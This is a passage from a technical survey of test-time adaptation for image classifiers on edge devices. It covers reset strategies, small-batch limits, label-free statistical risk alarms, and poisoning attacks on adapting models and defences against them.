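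ETA uses both gates and still fell below the frozen network on Medium and Hard, so RDumb's advantage over it comes from the reset. Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using four kinds of corruption held out of the main tests. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% at 1,000 steps (64,000 pictures, at 64 per step) and 46.4% at 2,000, so the exact interval matters little once it is long enough. ETA needed only about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption, then declined more slowly than it had risen. A model that resets every 1,000 steps therefore spends most of its time near its best accuracy.

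RDumb rolls the model back to its baseline on a fixed schedule. The device doesn't have to detect harmful updates, which is a great advantage when it has no labels. Even with resets, an adapting model can do worse than a frozen one. Press and colleagues tried nine networks on the Hard level, and one of them, a Swin transformer, scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% when frozen.

A full reset erases useful learning along with the errors, so if the same fog returns every morning, the camera has to learn about it again after each reset. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each RDumb reset. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points on average, and the model then needed 214 batches to recover. The average reset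 therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points at first and helped only later, by preventing collapse.

### Choosing when and what to reset

Lim and colleagues propose Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which resets the model when its answers become too concentrated, and usually resets only part of it. For each batch the program averages the network's raw scores, turns the averages into probabilities p̂_c, and computes

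C = Σ p̂_c log p̂_c

C is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 categories, it is −6.91 when the probabilities are spread evenly and 0 when one category has all the probability. The program keeps a running average of past values, C̄, and triggers a reset when C exceeds it. After each reset, C̄ is deliberately set high, at −6.21 for ResNet-50, and then falls towards its normal level, which gives the model some time before the next reset can occur.

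How much the program resets depends on the excess. It restores a share r of the layers, counting back from the output:

r = 0.5 + 20(C − C̄)

up to a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 restores the last 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 restores them all. Lim and colleagues start from the output because earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt the last layers first.

The program also tries to recover useful knowledge from before the reset. It keeps averages of past parameter values, θ̄, together with a measure F̄ of how strongly the loss reacted to each parameter. During later learning it adds a penalty to the loss:

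λ Σ F̄_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

The penalty pulls important parameters back towards their earlier adapted values and leaves unimportant ones mostly free to change. Every step between resets counts equally in the average, because favouring recent values would mostly preserve the parameters from just before a reset, when they are most likely to be corrupted. The factor λ grows when the adapted and frozen models disagree on more pictures, which Lim and colleagues take as a sign of difficult conditions.

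They added ASR to several existing methods and tested the combinations on the same long benchmark. One of those methods, ROID, already blends some of the original weights back in as it learns. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
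| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Lim and colleagues describe the 6.8-point absolute gain on Hard as a 44% improvement on the previous best. The model still gets almost four out of five pictures wrong. On the other two levels, ASR gains one to three points over fixed resets. ReservoirTTA, a rival add-on, did slightly better than ASR on both of those levels when each was combined with EATA.

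ASR's advantage was clearest when the same conditions returned. In a test that repeated four corruptions 20 times, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last with ASR, but only from 35.6% to 35.8% with fixed resets. On one Hard run where each corruption lasted for a random time, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

Lim and colleagues' full method averaged 38.3% accuracy across the three levels. Always resetting the last half of the layers gave 37.9%, and resetting every layer gave 35.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the early layers, and the formula for r adds little. Removing the recovery penalty lowered accuracy by only half a point, so an engineer with little memory to spare could probably leave it out.

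About 38% of ASR's resets still did harm, though the average harm was 2.5 points instead of 11.6, and recovery took 32 batches instead of 214. The settings also depend on the network, so the factor of 20 in the formula for r becomes 0.1 for a vision transformer. Lim and colleagues tuned the settings on a small part of one Hard run and found that small changes made little difference, but a team with a different network would need some labelled data to tune its own.

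Small networks, the ones most likely to fit on a device, gained less. With ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, ROID scored 45.3% on Easy without ASR and 45.6% with it. On Hard it scored 0.1%, no better than guessing, with either kind of reset or none.

The two groups' results for the same method can also differ widely, so a method that looks safe in one implementation may not be safe in another. EATA scored 8.7% on Hard in the RDumb study, but only 0.8%, below the frozen network, when Lim and colleagues reran it. For the RDumb study, Press and colleagues had changed one of EATA's components because the original software used clean pictures that a deployed model would not have.

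### Small batches and streams with one category

All these methods were developed with batches of about 64 pictures. A doorbell camera may take one picture at a time, and a small chip may not have the memory to train on more than a few. With so few pictures, the estimates of m and s become unreliable. If the pictures are independent, the error in the mean is 1/8 of a standard deviation with 64 pictures and 1/2 with four. With a single picture, normalisation removes the differences in overall level that set it apart from other pictures.

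Lim and colleagues tested very small batches on one of the Easy runs. With four pictures per batch, ROID scored 16.9%, ROID with fixed resets 17.9%, and ROID with ASR 25.6%. With two, the scores were 0.1%, 5.9% and 6.5%. With one, all the methods scored close to chance. ASR was the best of the three, but a frozen network, which doesn't depend on batch size, scored 33.9% on this run, so the device would have done better not to adapt with batches of four pictures or fewer.

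They suggest collecting pictures until there are enough for a proper batch. That solves the noise problem, but the pictures may still be too similar. If a camera faces a fox den, nearly all of its pictures show foxes. The features that foxes share have high averages in every batch, so subtracting the batch average m removes the information that distinguishes a fox from a badger. The entropy step adds the runaway effect from the example with the two animals.

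Concentrated predictions are also ambiguous, because a collapsed model and a healthy one outside a fox den both predict "fox" most of the time. ASR's running average handles lasting imbalance, since C̄ rises along with C, but a sudden run of foxes can still trigger an unnecessary reset. Lim and colleagues argue that this is harmless or even useful, because such a batch would have biased the model anyway. In one test, a lower threshold with more false alarms did improve accuracy. However, the rule doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, as a proper statistical alarm would.

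They also rearranged the shorter benchmark so that pictures of the same category tended to arrive together. ROID dropped only from 49.5% to 49.1% with ASR, and from 48.0% to 47.7% with fixed resets, while another method, DATTA, dropped from 34.6% to 3.3%. The result for ASR is encouraging, but the stream still contained 1,000 categories and came in large batches, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen with a camera that sees one animal for a week, or with someone who deliberately holds the same object in front of the lens.

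Lim and colleagues report that ROID with ResNet-50 takes 0.125 seconds per batch of 64 pictures, or 0.200 seconds with ASR. They probably measured these speeds on a large graphics card. Adapting the network needs little extra memory because the method adjusts only about 53,000 of its 25.5 million parameters, but the device also has to store a second copy of the whole network for the resets.

### Adapting on a Raspberry Pi

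Small devices rarely have the time and power to learn from every batch. Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, therefore tested a routine in which the device saves up pictures, adapts when it can, stores the result, and uses that model unchanged until the next session. They also froze m and s between sessions, because values from a small batch quickly overfit it. This makes their accuracy figures lower than those in most other studies.

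One study compared five methods, including Tent and SAR, on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. SHOT usually did best. It groups pictures by their features, gives each group a provisional label, and trains the network on those labels. On pictures with heavy random noise, a frozen ResNet-26, a fairly small network, got 26.9% right. After adapting with SHOT, it got 37% right with 128 pictures, about 47% with 256, about 61% with 512, and about 74% with 8,192. None of the methods helped much with 64 pictures or fewer, and Tent and SAR did not improve accuracy with up to 512.

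So the main delay may be the wait for enough data. Someone who photographs 20 birds a day needs almost four weeks to collect 512 pictures, and by then the season may have changed. Storage can also be an obstacle. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, 512 uncompressed colour pictures take 77 megabytes. A phone can easily hold that, but it is over a hundred times the memory of the microcontrollers described earlier.

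Adapting on more pictures does not always improve accuracy. With a vision transformer, SHOT's accuracy fell from 80% after 4,096 pictures to 72% after 8,192. Danilowski and colleagues could not fully explain this drop. Without labels, a device has no direct way to detect such a drop and stop adapting in time.

Adapting a model on only a few categories can still improve its overall accuracy. When Danilowski and colleagues adapted the network on two of the ten categories, with 960 pictures of each, SHOT raised accuracy across all ten from 26.9% to 57.4%. Noise affects pictures of trucks and frogs in much the same way, so correcting for it on one category can help with the others.

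When the saved pictures contained several kinds of corruption, none of the methods improved the network significantly, and SHOT often made it worse. Pictures with different corruptions were mixed together in the network's features, so SHOT's grouping step gave some of them wrong labels. A phone that collects pictures for a month will have this kind of mix, with sunny, rainy and blurred pictures stored together. SHOT's accuracy was also lower when each picture had three corruptions at once, at 39.1% compared with 79.9% for a single corruption.

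Danilowski and colleagues also showed that a small test can easily overstate a method's accuracy. After adapting on 128 pictures, SHOT scored 45.3% on those same pictures but 37.1% on the full set of 10,000. In another test, accuracy rose sharply when the device adapted on three categories, because the frozen network tended to label noisy pictures as frogs, and frogs happened to be among the chosen categories in four of the five runs.

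The study measured the methods' resource use on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a single-board computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which has a graphics processor. On the Pi, peak memory with SHOT was 1.08 times that of the network without adaptation. With T3A, which adjusts only the final classification step and needs no backpropagation, it was 1.05 times the same baseline, but T3A did not improve accuracy under heavy corruption. SAR used the processor most heavily. These ratios suggest that a board of this size has enough memory for adaptation. The study does not report how long a session takes or how much energy it uses, and an engineer would need both figures to decide how often a battery-powered camera can adapt.

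*LeanTTA* (2025) proposes a method for edge devices that uses no backpropagation and is stateless, so it carries nothing over from one input to the next. It is designed for quantised networks, which save memory by storing numbers at low precision. A stateless method can't accumulate errors and never needs a reset, but it also can't build on what it learned from earlier images.

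## A statistical alarm for a model that keeps changing

Resets limit the damage from bad updates, but the owner can't tell from them whether the model still works well enough to use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm that goes off when an adapting model's error has risen too far, with a proven limit on the chance of a false alarm.

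The alarm has to work without labels, on a model that changes with every batch. It also has to account for repeated checks, because a device that keeps checking itself will eventually raise a false alarm. If each daily check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 51% after two weeks and over 99% after 100 days.

Changes in the inputs aren't enough to show whether a model's error has risen. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from a study of income prediction that used American survey data. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Error can also rise when the inputs haven't changed at all.

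### A bound that holds at every check

The risk of a model is its expected loss. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate. Let R_k be the risk of the model as it stands at step k, on the kind of pictures arriving then. The running risk is the average so far:

R̄_t = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_t)/t

Each term belongs to a different version of the model. The alarm should go off if R̄_t exceeds R_0 + ε, where R_0 is the original model's risk under the original conditions and ε is the increase the owner will tolerate.

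The team keeps a calibration set of labelled pictures from the original conditions and uses it to calculate an upper bound U on R_0. For the running risk, the team needs a lower bound L_t that stays valid however often the device checks it. A sequence of such bounds is called a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at each check, but a 95% confidence sequence keeps the chance of ever being wrong to at most 5%.

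A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted chance of error, α, among the checks, with α/(t(t + 1)) for check t. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, then gives

L_t = observed error − √( ln(t(t + 1)/α) / 2n )

where n is the number of pictures so far. The logarithm grows much more slowly than n, so the margin still shrinks. Schirmer and colleagues use a tighter version that takes the observed variance into account.

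The alarm goes off when

L_t > U + ε

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) introduced this rule for a fixed model with labelled data. Schirmer and colleagues extend it to a model that changes at every step. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues allow 2.5% for U and 17.5% for L_t. The total of 20% is high for a device that is expensive to take out of service.

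Suppose a wildlife camera's original model gets 20% of 1,000 calibration pictures wrong. The margin for U is √(ln(1/0.025)/2000), or 4.3 percentage points, so U is 24.3%. (Schirmer and colleagues print this formula without the factor of 2 in the denominator, which gives a wider margin of 6.1 points.) With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off when L_t exceeds 29.3%.

Suppose for now that pictures arrive in batches of 32 and someone labels them all. If the observed error is 40% from the start, L_t is 29.2% after eight batches and 29.6% after nine, so the alarm goes off after 288 pictures. If the error is only 32%, the alarm takes 278 batches, or almost 8,900 pictures.

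The running average also makes the alarm slow to react after a long good period. If the camera processes 100 batches with 20% error before the error jumps to 40%, the alarm takes another 154 batches to go off. After 1,000 good batches, it takes about 1,090. The owner could restart the average every month, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is much worse than a false alarm. They suggest limiting how often false alarms occur on average, instead of the chance that one ever occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method of this kind, and its expected delay shortens as the harm increases.

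### Counting uncertain answers instead of errors

Without labels, the device can't observe the error that goes into L_t. Schirmer and colleagues replace it with the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the highest probability it gives to any category. If the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.7 and everything else less, the uncertainty is 0.3. The device flags every picture whose uncertainty is above a threshold λ. The error rate is then

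error = flagged − flagged but right + unflagged but wrong

The device can count only the flagged pictures. The method therefore replaces "flagged but right" with F_0, the share of such pictures when the original model runs on the calibration set, and leaves out the last term:

lower bound = flagged − F_0

This works if, averaged over the steps so far, the share of pictures flagged despite a correct prediction is at most F_0 plus the share left unflagged despite a wrong one. Two imaginary cases with F_0 = 6% show what happens when this assumption holds and when it fails.

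| Share of pictures | Model makes more errors | Model is only less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 33% | 15% |
| Flagged but right | 12% | 30% |
| Unflagged but wrong | 7% | 5% |
| All flagged | 45% | 45% |
| True error | 40% | 20% |
| Lower bound | 39% | 39% |

In the first case, the bound is correct and close to the true error. In the second, 30% is more than 6% + 5%, so the assumption fails, the bound is far too high, and the device would raise a false alarm. The device can't distinguish the two cases because it flags 45% of the pictures in both.

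The calculation also needs statistical margins for F_0 and for the flagged share. If the team allows a 2.5% chance of error for F_0 and 15% for the flagged share, the alarm in the first case goes off at batch 53, compared with batch 9 when it used labels.

The threshold λ can't stay fixed, because methods such as Tent make the model more confident over time. A threshold that flags a third of the pictures in the morning might flag none by the evening. After each update, the device therefore runs the new model on the calibration set and chooses the λ with the highest F1 score:

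F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts wrong answers that λ flags, FP counts right answers that it flags, and FN counts wrong answers that it misses. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as wrong answers tend to be more uncertain than right ones. This matters because adapting to noisy pictures with Tent tripled the gap between confidence and accuracy in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).

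Recalibration takes a lot of computation and memory for a small device. With batches of 32, the model has to process 1,000 calibration pictures for every 32 new ones, and at 224 by 224 pixels the set takes about 150 megabytes uncompressed. Schirmer and colleagues found that 100 calibration pictures worked nearly as well, with a slight delay when conditions changed gradually. However, using 100 pictures would widen the margin for U from 4.3 to 13.6 points by the Hoeffding formula above. Schirmer and colleagues also suggest recalibrating less often to save computation.

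The guarantee also requires a bounded loss, a calibration set that represents the original conditions, and independent pictures. A camera that takes ten nearly identical pictures of the same fox violates the last requirement. The formula counts them as ten observations, although they contain little more information than one, so the margin becomes too small.

### Tests with noise, portraits and satellite images

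Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods, Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, on four streams of images. The first contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the second contained ImageNet photographs with severe random noise. The third came from Yearbook, a set of portraits of American high-school students. A small network learned to sort the portraits by gender from pictures taken between 1930 and 1969, and was tested on pictures from 1970 to 2013. The fourth came from FMoW-Time, a set of satellite images in 62 categories of land use, with training data up to 2014 and test data from 2015 to 2017. The tolerance was 5 points in each case.

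| Stream | Change | Did the error exceed the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | No | None |
| ImageNet with noise | Sudden and severe | Yes, immediately | In under 25 batches |
| Yearbook | Moderate | Yes | Similarly prompt |
| FMoW-Time | Gradual | No, though it rose | None |

The results were the same for all four methods. On the noisy photographs, 25 batches contain 800 pictures. In another test, the noise increased step by step, and the bound calculated without labels stayed close to the one calculated with them, so the missing labels added little delay.

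Simpler alternatives did worse. Treating the uncertainty directly as the error caused a false alarm on ordinary photographs with CoTTA and missed the rise in error on Yearbook with every method. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) had proposed a label-free bound for models that stay fixed. When Schirmer and colleagues applied that bound to adapting models, it caused the same false alarm and missed the severe noise in three of five cases.

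The researchers had the correct labels for all these pictures, so they could check the assumption about flagged pictures. It held at most steps, with small violations early in FMoW-Time, when the statistical margins are widest and can compensate. The only lasting violation occurred with an unadapted network under severe noise. An owner in the field would have to label some of the new pictures to make this check. The experiments ran on a 48-gigabyte Nvidia workstation card, and the researchers don't report how the alarm would perform on an edge device.

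### A model that is confidently wrong

The method measures uncertainty with the same model that may be failing. If a collapsed model labels every animal "fox" with near certainty, a fixed threshold flags nothing and the alarm doesn't go off. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because unflagged errors only push the lower bound further below the true error, but there is no similar guarantee for missed alarms.

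Schirmer and colleagues tested this by running Tent on slightly noisy ImageNet photographs with a deliberately high learning rate of 0.1. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. Within a few steps, the model gave the same answer for every picture, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the model kept using many categories and the alarm did not go off.

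Recalibration probably explains this success. With 1,000 labelled calibration pictures spread over 1,000 categories, a model that gives one answer for everything gets only about one right. The threshold with the highest F1 score is then low enough to flag nearly every calibration picture, so the device also flags most new pictures, even if their uncertainty is tiny.

A partial failure would be harder to detect. Suppose a model still classifies the clear calibration pictures correctly but confidently labels every badger in fog as a fox. Recalibration uses only the clear pictures, so it doesn't lower the threshold, and the wrong answers in fog stay unflagged. The collapse test covers neither this case nor the slow decline over millions of pictures that Press and colleagues found. In a slow decline, a long good record would also delay the alarm.

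The alarm failed for some methods that adapt only the final layer, such as T3A. Early in adaptation, these methods produced similar uncertainties for right and wrong answers, and the alarm missed severe noise. Schirmer and colleagues obtained a tighter bound by replacing uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the nearest category's reference point. An engineer therefore has to choose a measure that suits the adaptation method and check it with labelled data.

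*AETTA* (Lee et al., 2024) estimates the adapted model's error from how often its predictions differ from those of copies with some units randomly switched off. The method estimates accuracy directly but does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels instead. At each step, a second model labels 15 pictures, and one picture with a true label helps correct that model's bias. The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how poor the second model is.

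In their test on small images with increasing noise, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. This method raised the alarm at about step 760, and an alarm using only the true labels did so at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free alarm never went off. The test put it at somewhat of a disadvantage because the monitored network was frozen, and Schirmer and colleagues had already said their calibration procedure needed more work for frozen models.

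Labels that arrive rarely add a further delay. Cao points out that with one label every 100 rounds, if a change occurs just after a label, the monitor gets no new label for 99 rounds. Changes in the inputs could trigger requests for extra labels during that gap, with the alarm still depending only on labels. But a harmless change in the inputs can then lead to requests for nearly every label.

### What to do after an alarm

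An alarm is evidence that the running risk has exceeded the tolerance. The cause could be fog, a collapsed model, or both. In Schirmer and colleagues' procedure, the device stops adapting when the alarm goes off, and the owner can then reset the model or take it out of service for retraining.

A reset may make things worse, because the alarm compares the adapted model under current conditions with the original model under the original ones. Suppose the original model has an error rate of 20% on clear pictures and 60% on foggy ones, and adaptation has reduced the error in fog to 40%. The alarm is justified because 40% is higher than the original 20%, but a reset would raise the error to 60%. If the model has collapsed, a reset is likely to help.

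Running the frozen model alongside the adapted one and computing a label-free lower bound on each model's error rate wouldn't show which to use. A model with a bound of 30% could still make more errors than one with a bound of 35%.

*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) examines whether unlabelled data contain enough information to choose the best response. In its mathematical model, the options are to do nothing or to subtract the batch average from the inputs. Because the average is noisy, subtracting it is better than doing nothing only when the shift exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs in the batch.

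They also tested modern adaptation methods on two public image benchmarks. Changing only the structure of the deployment could reverse which action was best, even though overall statistics that ignore the order of the pictures stayed the same. Any rule that relies only on those statistics would choose the same action in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

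## Poisoned inputs during adaptation

Attackers can also deliberately corrupt adaptation through poisoning, which means feeding a learning system chosen inputs so that it learns something harmful. A frozen classifier may misclassify a picture that an attacker has altered, but the picture doesn't change the model. An adapting classifier also updates itself on the altered picture, so the attacker can change how it classifies every later picture.

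A poisoned input can do harm by changing the parameters, which keep the effect of an update, or by changing how the rest of its batch is processed. Methods such as Tent recalculate each feature's mean and standard deviation from the current batch, so the pictures in it immediately affect one another. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary pictures. If 6 of the 64 pictures in a batch come from an attacker and have a value of 10 for that feature, the mean rises to 0.94 and the standard deviation to 3.1. After normalisation, the ordinary pictures differ from one another in that feature only about a third as much as they should.

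A defence called MedBN replaces the mean with the median, which in this example would move by only about 0.13. However, the median fails once the attacker supplies more than half of the batch. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences against poisoning assume that only a small share of the data is poisoned. This assumption is risky for a camera, because one person could control everything in its view for an hour.

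Most of the research is about a model on a server that attackers and ordinary users share. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends this research to federated systems, in which many devices help train a common model and each adapts it to its own user. To poison a model on a private device, an attacker has to reach the sensor or tamper with its data. The experiments below all used image collections, so they are only indirect evidence about edge devices.

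### Early attacks and recovery

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) describes an attack on test-time training (TTT), in which a network keeps training during use on a side task, working out how far a picture has been rotated. This training also changes the layers that the side task shares with the classifier. The classifier started at 90.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A few dozen chosen inputs seriously damaged its accuracy, and about 1,000 reduced it to chance. Images of random pixels had no effect, and ordinary noisy pictures did less harm and acted more slowly. In preliminary tests, skipping updates on pictures that the network was already confident about slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

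In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on four adaptation methods. They assumed the attacker knows which method the model uses, can send it pictures, and has data similar to the model's training set. The attacker can't see the model's parameters, design or even its answers, and can't control when the poisoned pictures arrive. The table shows the effect of sending only poisoned pictures. The rows use different networks and test pictures, so they are only roughly comparable.

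| Method | What it updates | Poisoned pictures | Test pictures | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | The layers that extract features | 100 | CIFAR-10, blurred | 36.9 points |
| DUA | Running averages of m and s | 10 | CIFAR-100, unaltered | 34.4 points |
| Tent | m, s, γ and β | 8,000 | CIFAR-10, changed contrast | 15.2 points |
| RPL | The same, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels | 8,000 | CIFAR-10, changed contrast | 10.1 points |

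The DUA result is a fall from 76.20% to 41.83%. (The study's introduction credits it to TTT, but the results section gives it for DUA.)

The damage was smaller when clean pictures were mixed in with the poisoned ones. After 100 inputs, TTT scored 93.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures if none of the inputs were poisoned, 88.5% if half were, and 86.6% if 80% were. When 20% of the inputs were poisoned, Tent lost 2.9 points on unaltered pictures and 11.6 points on pictures with changed contrast.

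The models also recovered once they received enough clean data. After 500 poisoned pictures followed by 500 clean ones, DUA scored 66.2% on blurred pictures, almost the same as after only 50 poisoned ones (66.6%). When the order was reversed, it scored 44.4%. DUA recovers because it stores running averages. Late in the stream, each new picture replaces about 0.5% of the stored value, so after 500 clean pictures only 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 8%, of the earlier influence remains. The other three methods showed broadly the same trend.

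Adapting to clean data first gave less protection. TTT gained 8.5 points of accuracy from 5,000 clean pictures, then lost 22.6 points after 100 poisoned ones. Cong and colleagues note that a temporary loss of accuracy can cause an accident even if the model later recovers.

### Did the attacks assume too much?

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger. An attack called DIA assumed that the attacker could read the model's current parameters and see the other users' pictures in the same batch. Su and colleagues also object that the attack by Cong and colleagues, called TePA, delivered its poison before normal use began. (This is true of its main experiments, but Cong and colleagues tested mixed streams too.)

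Su and colleagues propose a threat model in which the attacker knows the model's design and original parameters, as with a public download, but not its current parameters. The attacker can't see other users' pictures and has to send poisoned ones alongside them during normal use. Every picture the attacker sends counts towards a limit, because a flood of queries from one user could trigger an alert.

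They adapted the older attacks to these rules and added two of their own. One uses pictures that make the model very uncertain, and the other uses pictures it gets wrong with high confidence. The table shows the percentage of other users' pictures that the model misclassified in tests on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. A frozen network got 43.8% wrong.

| Method | No attack | DIA | TePA | Confident errors | High uncertainty |
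|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 17.0 |

Under the tighter rules, the older attacks did little harm except to Tent. The new ones made Tent and EATA worse than the frozen network but barely affected CoTTA and ROID. On the larger ImageNet-C collection, the frozen network got 82% wrong, and every adapting method tested did better than that under every attack, so switching adaptation off for fear of poisoning would have reduced accuracy. CoTTA's resistance to these attacks doesn't make it safe in general, because it was less accurate than the frozen network in the long test by Press and colleagues, which had no attacker.

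Su and colleagues' threat model restricts the attacker more than earlier ones in some ways and less in others. Their attacker knows the model's original parameters and uses its answers to build a copy of it. Cong and colleagues allowed neither. By default, half of all pictures are poisoned, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, compared with 12.5% in the 2023 study. With smaller poisoned shares, the results depended strongly on the adaptation method. A share of 10% raised Tent's error from 20.7% to 39.2% with the uncertain pictures, but neither attack raised SAR's error by more than about one percentage point.

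### Testing defences

Cong and colleagues tried four defences for TTT. Training the original model on poisoned examples stopped the fall in accuracy, but it lowered the starting accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long. Reducing the number of colours, randomly resizing the images and compressing them as JPEGs didn't stop the attack.

Su and colleagues instead looked at what the more resistant methods had in common. They started with simple entropy minimisation and added one feature after another. The figures are again the percentage of other users' pictures that the model got wrong.

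| Defence | Confident errors | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Entropy filter | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Filter and altered copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Filter, altered copies and slow averaging | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| Random restoration alone | 29.7 | 50.7 |
| All four | 20.4 | 20.3 |

With "altered copies", the model must give consistent answers for a picture and randomly changed versions of it, which tends to disrupt a carefully tuned disturbance. Slow averaging keeps a second copy of the model that follows the updates gradually and guides further learning. Together, the first three defences brought the error almost back to the 19.7% measured without an attack.

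*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) builds on the idea of altered copies with a defence called SAFER. It makes four randomly altered versions of each picture, each with blur or another smoothing step, and the network processes these along with the original. SAFER measures how closely the features of each version correlate with those of the others, discards the version that correlates least, and averages the predictions for the rest, giving more weight to versions that correlate more. The adaptation method then learns from this average. An attacker's disturbance is strongest in the original picture, so SAFER should usually discard that version.

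One experiment used SAFER with Tent on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attacker didn't know the model's parameters and could change each pixel by only about 3% of the brightness range. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Defence | No attack | Half of pictures attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35 | 53.08 | 27.83 |
| JPEG compression | 84.59 | 80.12 | 75.82 |
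| SAFER with a plain average | 84.34 | 80.39 | 76.78 |
| SAFER | 84.55 | 80.75 | 79.83 |

These figures include the attacked pictures, so they combine errors on those pictures with the harm to other users. A frozen network, which can't learn from poison, also fell from an average accuracy of 80.1% to 37.6% when all the pictures were attacked. Much of Tent's drop in accuracy therefore comes from an ordinary adversarial attack, and the figures don't show how well SAFER protects other users. MedBN averaged 25.0% on the fully attacked stream, but a median can't help when every picture in the batch is poisoned.

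JPEG compression alone came within 0.7 points of SAFER when half the pictures were attacked. This matters on a small device because SAFER runs five versions of each picture through the network, which takes about five times the computation. Cong and colleagues found compression useless, possibly because their attacker could make changes four times as large, on much smaller pictures.

SAFER can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On clean photographs from one collection of everyday objects, adding SAFER lowered Tent's accuracy from 73.4% to 68.6%. Its protection collapsed when Koziak and Guo tried an attack designed to account for SAFER's random alterations.

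### What filters, limits and resets let through

Filtering by confidence stops inputs that make the model unsure, which are especially harmful to entropy minimisation because they cause large updates. With ten categories, the strict filter in the defence test accepted a picture only if its entropy was below 0.115, or about 97.5% confidence if the rest of the probability goes to a single category. It halved the error from the uncertain pictures, but the error from the confidently wrong ones only fell from 54.1% to 46.2%. Filtering also happens after the network has processed the batch, so a rejected picture can still distort m and s for the others.

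Limits on parameter change work best against short attacks. In Su and colleagues' version of slow averaging, a second copy of the model moves 0.1% of the way towards the updated model at each step. Ten poisoned steps can move it about 1% of the way, but 700 can move it halfway. The copy follows real changes in conditions just as slowly. An attacker may also need only a small change. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports a targeted attack that succeeded in about 13% of attempts against slow averaging, and in 41% after a simple modification, while the model's other predictions looked much as usual. A rule that resets the model when its predictions become too concentrated would probably miss this attack.

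A hard limit on the total distance from the baseline model, like the 5-unit limit on the pump detector, would at least stop an attacker from moving the parameters further and further over time. None of these studies tests such a limit. It would also be harder to set for a network, where a small parameter change in the wrong direction can change many answers.

Resets limit how long the effects of an update can last. Su and colleagues tested only a gradual form, random restoration, in which each parameter has a 1% chance of returning to its original value at every step. After 69 steps, about half of the parameters have been restored at least once. On its own, random restoration lowered the error from 54.1% to 29.7% with the confidently wrong pictures and from 73.9% to 50.7% with the uncertain ones. It added nothing once the other three defences were in place.

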